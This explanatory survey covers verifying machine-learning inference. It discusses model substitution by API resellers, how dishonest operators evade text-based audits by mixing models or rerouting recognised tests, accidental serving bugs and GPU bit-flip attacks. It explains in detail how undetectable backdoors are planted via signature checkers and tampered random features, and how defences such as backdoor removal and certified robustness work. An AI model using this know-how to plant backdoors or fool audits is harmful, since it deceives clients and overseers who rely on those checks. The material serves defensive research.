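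Some resellers also caused problems unrelated to the choice of model. Four returned tool calls in the first round although the request had forbidden them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and the account balance at one of the five showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. But Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to programming and set-up questions. If the answers were independent, this would put the rate for such requests below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The test would not have detected a reseller that attacks only valuable targets, or only long sessions containing passwords.

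### Why a difference does not identify its cause

A changed answer can come from a cheaper model, a compressed one, a hidden instruction, a different temperature, an old cached reply or a bug. Tests that examine only the output text usually cannot tell these causes apart. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a fingerprint matches a model other than the one on sale, but they add that a match does not establish what the operator intended. The operator may have bought access from another reseller and believed that reseller's claim about the model.

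Safety behaviour can differ between routes to a model as sharply as accuracy does. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, compared two routes to nominally the same version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model complied with 57% of harmful prompts through a free tier of OpenRouter, compared with 12% through Google. A safety filter on one route, a different system prompt or a different model could explain the gap.

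A reseller's test results can also change within weeks. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse. One reseller went from no significant difference on Astra to answering about a quarter fewer questions correctly. Wu and colleagues did not retest the official services against themselves in the same way, so nobody knows how many of the seven changes were noise. A client who audits a reseller only once, before signing up, learns little about the service a month later.

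### How an operator can evade the tests

The audits above assume that the service does not try to evade detection. Cai and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when it does, in a study that Zhang and colleagues describe as an audit of open-weight model services. They tried three kinds of cheating: serving a compressed version of the promised model, mixing in a cheaper model at random, and recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the promised model. They concluded that tests on text alone are unreliable against all three.

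Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect a provider secretly using a compressed model. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the compressed one 79%. If the auditor gives each a separate random set of questions, each set needs about 12,800 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. The choice of questions also matters, however. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and found that some questions revealed 4-bit weights while others hardly did, and that the best choice of questions depended on the model.

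Random mixing weakens Model Equality Testing even faster. If the service in the "yes" and "no" example sends only 10% of requests to the substitute, "yes" makes up 78% of its answers instead of 80%, and the MMD falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. The MMD shrinks with the square of the share replaced, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers.

Questions that the substitute gets wrong in a recognisable way are more efficient. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives the number of queries needed as

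m = ln(1/δ)/(εq),

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. With ε = 10%, q = 20% and δ = 5%, that is about 150 queries. The calculation treats a giveaway as certain proof. If honest answers sometimes look the same, the auditor needs more.

Neither calculation helps against an operator who recognises the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2026) tries to make the test harder to recognise by asking each question only once. As *DiFR* explains the method, the auditor also generates about 100 answers to the question on a local copy of the model and records where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks over many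 questions indicates a substitute. Zhu et al. report that the test still works against operators who reroute suspected tests. Because it requires a local copy, nobody outside the company can use it on a closed model.

Cai and colleagues argue that log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each token, are misleading as a check on open models in production. Even slight compression changes them, but so do rounding differences between honest hosts. The auditor therefore has to allow a tolerance, and the changes from careful compression may fall within it. Many services also don't provide log-probabilities, and a dishonest one could falsify them.

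Averaging over many requests can reveal changes that noise would hide in a single request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares average log-probabilities over time and asks for only one token per request, which makes regular checks cheap. If random noise typically moves a value by 0.02 and a change to the model moves it by 0.005, averaging a hundred independent requests reduces the noise to 0.002, and the change becomes visible. Because the method only detects changes, it misses a service that has run the wrong model since its first day. A service that moves the same model to new GPUs may also look as if it has switched models.

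Cai and colleagues concluded that trusted execution environments were the only viable way at the time to get strong guarantees, provided that operators adopt them. Their case against text-only tests still looks right for subtle or adaptive cheating. Their case for trusted execution environments is now weaker, because the bus attacks of late 2025 showed that an operator with cheap equipment can forge attestations, and FlashProve and Sable have since produced proofs for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights.

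Supporters of sampling also reply that most clients do not need a strong guarantee for each answer. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the Cai study, also co-wrote *IMMACULATE*, which takes this position. But all of these remedies need the operator's cooperation. A customer of an uncooperative reseller can use only text tests, which can expose little beyond crude fraud.

### Wrong answers that nobody intended

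Some of the best-documented failures were accidents at companies that had strong reasons to run the right model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models that August and September.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

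The third bug most resembles the rounding problems in the previous section. The compiler ran some steps in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the list of candidates. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. When they rewrote the code in August and removed the workaround, they exposed another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

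Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but a customer who saw only the text could not have distinguished these bugs from a deliberate attempt to save computing power.

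Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the weights had changed, so a check of their hash would have passed. Attestation would have certified the faulty software if that was the approved version. A proof that covered the choice of tokens would have failed when the compiler bug dropped the most probable token. Re-running requests on other hardware could also have exposed that bug, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Audits of resellers treat the official service as the standard, so if that service has a bug, an auditor could blame the reseller for the model maker's fault.

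Another kind of accident is silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result and reports no error. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google found a few processor cores with this fault per several thousand machines. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, a service with 10,000 GPUs might expect one such interruption about every two weeks. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because Meta could count only the corruption it noticed. Individual answers are monitored far less closely than a training run, and one faulty chip can spoil many of them before anybody removes it.

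### Deliberate attacks on memory

Researchers showed with GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor that an attacker can corrupt a model on certain graphics cards, but the demonstrations do not show how often anyone has done so to a working service. Audits of commercial services cannot measure this either, because a test of the output text would not distinguish a flipped bit from a bad chat template. Researchers have also extracted models from phone apps, which shows how exposed the models are but not whether criminals use them.

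Attacks that ruin a model's accuracy or repeatedly crash the card would be hard to overlook, but an operator may conclude that the card is failing and replace it. A backdoor like *OneFlip*'s might leave no trace, because reloading the model removes the damage. Anthropic needed weeks to trace even faults that affected many users and that nobody was trying to hide.

A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. Suppose one attack in 20 is noticed, traced to its cause and made public. After 58 attacks, there would still be about a 5% chance that none had become known (0.95^58 ≈ 0.05).

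Judging by the attackers' incentives, model substitution is probably far more common than attacks that flip bits in GPU memory. Flipping bits takes rare skill, a vulnerable card and a place on the same machine as the victim, and the attacker then has to profit from a wrong prediction. A reseller who swaps models needs none of this and earns money on every request, so a client of a cheap reseller should worry about substitution first. A hospital or bank that shares GPUs with strangers has more reason to worry about memory attacks, because a single wrong answer there could be worth a lot to somebody.

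## Does a correctly executed model give a correct prediction?

Proofs, sealed hardware and re-runs check only that the agreed model produced the answer, so they cannot detect an adversarial example. In the thousand-input example from the first section, an honest operator who receives the altered input can prove that the model produced the wrong answer, a sealed chip will sign that answer, and a second machine will get the same result apart from rounding.

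*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that research on verifiable machine learning has concentrated on proving that computations were run correctly and has established far less about the quality of the models. Even proof that an accuracy test was run correctly doesn't establish that the model is accurate, because whoever designs the test can choose favourable data, metrics or settings.

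Most adversarial examples exploit unintended weaknesses, but a dishonest trainer can also build in a weakness that only the trainer can exploit.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on data it kept back and finds that the classifier is accurate. But the company has a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the classifier approves the loan, and the company sells this service to applicants. The bank's tests miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the right changes.

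A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The trainer divides the input values into, say, 128 groups and makes a secret list of whether each group should have an odd or even number of positive values. The trainer then adds a small circuit to the model that checks each group against the list. An ordinary input passes all 128 checks with probability 2^−128. The trainer can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one value per group. But anyone who reads the secret list in the model's weights can do the same.

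A digital signature solves this problem for the trainer. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The trainer puts a signature checker next to the original model h and treats each input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y and a string σ. The altered model h̃ then works as follows:

h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y); otherwise h(w, y, σ).

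To get a chosen answer, the trainer signs (w, y) and writes y and the signature into the input. On a greyscale scan of 512 by 512 pixels, a common 512-bit signature and the bit y would fit into the last bit of each of 513 pixels. This changes at most 0.2% of the pixels, each by one brightness step. Someone who collects many altered scans still cannot make a new one. Reading the weights doesn't help either, because they contain only the public key.

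The construction works for any model if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. A client who trusts the commitment in a proof of inference already assumes that they exist.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by what an efficient testing program A can achieve. If A outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, then

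|Pr[A outputs 1 on h̃] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. What this guarantees depends on how much of the model A can see.

With query access, A chooses inputs and sees the answers. The signature backdoor is undetectable with this access, because finding even one input on which h and h̃ differ would require forging a signature. With full access, A also sees every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the training data. The signature backdoor is then detectable, because an inspector can easily find the signature checker in the weights (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026).

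For full access, the 2022 paper has a different construction, which applies to networks with one hidden layer. One version computes

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer draws vectors that look random but share a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector k to the input changes every gᵢ·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. The whole number doesn't affect the cosine, but the half changes the sign of every term, since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), and so the answer changes sign too. Telling these vectors from random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers also use to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

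The trainer tampers only with the random numbers and runs the rest of the training honestly. A proof that the agreed training program ran on the agreed data would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the randomness. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vaikuntanathan, one of the paper's authors, compared this attack with Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor. A weakness for the attacker is that the same k works on every input, so anyone who obtains an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor too.

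*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) criticises the full-access result for covering only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and for not being tested on a real architecture. A later method hides backdoors in arbitrary networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Clients should not count on these limits lasting. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies deep networks whose weights are visible and aims for backdoors that even unlimited computing power would not reveal.

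### What a client can conclude

A client who verifies execution no longer has to trust the operator but still has to trust whoever trained the model. If the trainer planted a backdoor, the commitment is to the backdoored weights, so every proof will still be valid. Accuracy tests are still worthwhile because they catch inaccurate models, but they give no assurance about inputs prepared by someone who has the backdoor's key.

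Further training may not remove a backdoor either. One step removed nearly all the hardware-triggered backdoors described earlier, but those depended on an easily broken near-tie. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that the gradient of every loss function with respect to its weights is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the network and any backdoor in it unchanged. However, a client who noticed that training changed nothing would have good reason to be suspicious.

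The theorem shows what a malicious trainer could do, not that most purchased models contain backdoors. To exploit a backdoor, the trainer or a customer must still get an altered input to the model. A hospital that controls the path from its scanner to the classifier leaves few opportunities for this.

A client who chooses the training program and buys only computing power can do better by demanding proof that the training followed that program. The client can supply the random numbers used in training or have several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one server is honest. This helps much less when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise, because the client may not know which training program to demand.

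### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a client might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the client picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The chance that at least one of the three calls fails is at most 45%. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the majority answer therefore almost always gives the right sum, without the client having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

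A similar method works for a model if the right answers are close to a linear function of the input. Suppose the right answer is 2x + 1, and a backdoor makes the model return 0 at x = 9. The client asks about two other points, say 3 and 5, and gets 7 and 11. The straight line through these results gives the correct answer, 19, at x = 9. When an input consists of many numbers, the client picks two random points on a line through that input and calculates the answer in the same way, then repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The attacker can corrupt the answer at any chosen input, but corrupting the answers at most random inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate.

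This takes far fewer resources than training a new model. The client needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input values. But small errors grow as the client extends the line. Guaranteeing an error below δ for n input values requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of a linear function on most inputs. With 1,000 values and δ = 0.1, that is 0.000005. A second method improves on this if the noise in the true labels is benign.

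Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. In the yes-or-no case, the client can recover a complete clean model. The client uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from its own data.

All these guarantees rest on assumptions about the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the attacker cannot alter, and on knowing how the inputs are distributed. The only assumption about the model is that its average accuracy is good, which the client can test. But there is no reason to think that a diagnosis is close to a linear function of a scan's pixels, or to a shallow decision tree, so for medical images the result is a proof of principle, not yet a usable defence.

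The 2022 paper shows that randomised smoothing, a seemingly simpler defence, can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the trigger. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a trigger that survives it. The 2024 paper adds that a trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. The model then gives the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies of that input, and the certificate is valid but guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

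### Proving that the answer is right

For some tasks, the client can check the answer directly, however the operator produced it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then prove to a separate checking program that the answer is correct. The checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with only a small probability s, even from a prover with unlimited computing power.

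As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a model to find greatest common divisors and prove its results. One way to prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is to note that 6 divides both and that

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, which equals 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. A client can check this in moments, and the check works equally well whether the answer came from the promised model, a cheaper one or one with a flipped bit.

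The checker's guarantee holds for every input, but the model's success rate at proving its answers is only an average. If a model convinces the checker on 90% of questions, and s, the maximum chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, is 1%, then at least 89% of the model's answers are correct. On the other 10% of questions, the client may get no usable answer.

Someone also has to write a checker for the task, which is possible for arithmetic but not for deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained checkers, which could extend the idea to such tasks. But no theorem would guarantee that a trained checker is correct, and an attacker could look for inputs that fool it too.

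### Proving that the answer is stable

A weaker but more widely applicable guarantee is that no small change to the input would alter the answer. *Certified but Private* (2026), by Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, presents PANDA, which proves this without revealing the model's weights. PANDA builds on CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output above and below with linear functions of its input.

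Suppose one neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 3 for every picture within ε of the original. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its output is never above the line 0.75z + 0.75, which runs from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3. CROWN combines such lines layer by layer into a linear formula that bounds the difference between two final scores. The worst case of a linear formula is easy to find because it occurs when each input value moves by ε in the harmful direction, as in the thousand-input attack.

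Searching for good lines takes a lot of computation, so PANDA does it outside the proof, which shows only that the chosen lines are valid. For this type of neuron, checking the upper line at its two ends is enough. For smooth S-shaped functions, four points are enough.

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | CROWN without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text classifier, 2 layers of 128 | 23 s | 0.8 s | 0.00013 s |
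| Digit classifier, 4 layers of 1,024 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 0.44 s |
| The same size with an S-shaped function (tanh) | 334 s | 14.3 s | 0.46 s |

These times are for one processor core. *FairProof* (2024), by Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, describes an earlier system for proving fairness that could handle only about 100 parameters. PANDA's largest network has 2.9 million, about a quarter as many as ResNet-18.

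Zhong and colleagues timed versions of the proofs that do not hide the weights, and they estimate that full privacy would multiply the proving time by a small constant. They tested only inputs that CROWN had already certified. The proof covers an integer version of the model, and only experiments support extending the result to the original floating-point model. A rival system called Azkaban rigorously accounts for the rounding between the two versions, but its proofs are larger and slower. A different method, in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026), also hides the client's input but assumes that the server follows the protocol.

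A client can use such a proof even if it has only the altered scan. If the model gives the same answer for every picture within ε of the altered scan, and the original is one of those pictures, then the alteration did not change the answer. If an attack within that distance had changed the answer, no such proof could exist.

Undetectable backdoors limit certification. If a backdoored model's answer to every input can be reversed by a trigger within distance ε, a sound certifier can't certify any of that model's answers at that distance. An efficient certifier that often succeeded on honest models would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones, which contradicts undetectability. So for the one-layer networks in the 2022 result, every efficient, sound certifier must also fail on nearly all honest models if ε is large enough to include the trigger.

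### One scan and four threats

Suppose a hospital buys an image classifier from a supplier that hired a contractor to train it. The hospital runs the classifier on a rented GPU and keeps a trusted copy on its own slower machine for re-runs. The table compares how four problems would be handled under each of the four views.

| Problem | Hardened model | Proof of inference | Sealed hardware | Re-running a sample |
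|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters the scan before it reaches the model | Prevents small changes from working, if training or a certificate covers them | Misses it: the model really gives this answer | Misses it, though secret weights make the attack harder to prepare | Misses it: the second run gives the same answer |
| Another customer flips a bit in a weight | Limits damage from random flips; misses carefully chosen ones | Detects it if the answer changes, because no valid proof exists | Attestation misses a flip after start-up; memory checks may catch it | Detects it if a sampled scan shows the damage |
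| The operator runs a cheaper model | Misses it: the hardened model is not running | Detects it: the weights do not match the commitment | Prevents it if the program checks the weights and the signing key is safe | Detects regular substitution; usually misses a single case |
| The contractor planted a backdoor | Misses it in general; removal works only under strict conditions | Misses it: the backdoor is in the committed weights | Misses it: the chip runs the approved model | Misses it: both copies have the same backdoor |

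How quickly re-runs detect a flipped bit depends on how many predictions the flip affects. Suppose the hospital re-runs ten scans a day. If the flip ruins half of all predictions, the chance of catching it on the first day is 99.9%. If it affects only one scan in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 re-runs, or 300 days, to have a 95% chance of catching it.

### Combining the defences

A second classifier from an unrelated supplier gives partial protection against the problem in every row of the table. A signature that triggers a backdoor in one model would not work on the other, and the same flipped bit or substitution is unlikely to affect both if they run on different operators' machines. The hospital would send every disagreement to a radiologist. If each model is right on 95% of scans, there are only two possible answers and the errors are independent, the models will disagree on 9.5%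 of scans, or 19 out of 200 a day. The protection is weaker if both suppliers started from the same public model, because adversarial examples then transfer more easily and both models may have inherited the same backdoor.

A robustness proof can also serve as a proof of inference. The received scan is one of the pictures within ε, so a proof that one answer beats all the others for every such picture also establishes the committed model's answer for that scan. One proof therefore covers substitution, a damaging flip and small changes to the scan. For PANDA's largest network with the simpler type of neuron, proving 200 answers a day would take about 12.6 hours on one core. But that network classifies small pictures of handwritten digits, and a scan classifier would need far more computation. The proof would also fail to detect a backdoor that makes the model wrong about a particular patient's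 scans and all pictures close to them.

Randomised smoothing can interfere with checking a prediction by re-running the model, because it adds random noise and two honest runs can give different answers. Suppose the model gives one answer on 52% of noisy copies of a scan and a second answer on the rest, and the operator takes the majority answer from 101 copies. Two honest runs will then disagree about 45% of the time. The checker can avoid this by reusing the operator's seed, but an attacker who learns the seed before submitting a scan can tailor the scan to that noise, and the smoothing certificate then no longer applies. The client and operator should therefore finalise the scan first and then generate the seed together, so that neither can choose it.

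Removing a backdoor can also conflict with proofs of inference. If the client cleans the model and keeps the new version, it needs a new commitment. If it corrects one answer at a time, it must query the model on many random inputs and may want a proof for each query. If correcting an answer takes 100 queries, proving all of them takes 100 times as much work as proving one.

Keeping the weights secret causes the most serious conflict. Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs hide them, which makes adversarial examples harder to compute. But the client can then only query the model, and queries alone cannot reveal the signature backdoor in any model. The supplier could let an independent inspector examine the weights before it publishes the commitment. The inspector could find a plain signature checker, but not a backdoor built to withstand inspection of the weights.
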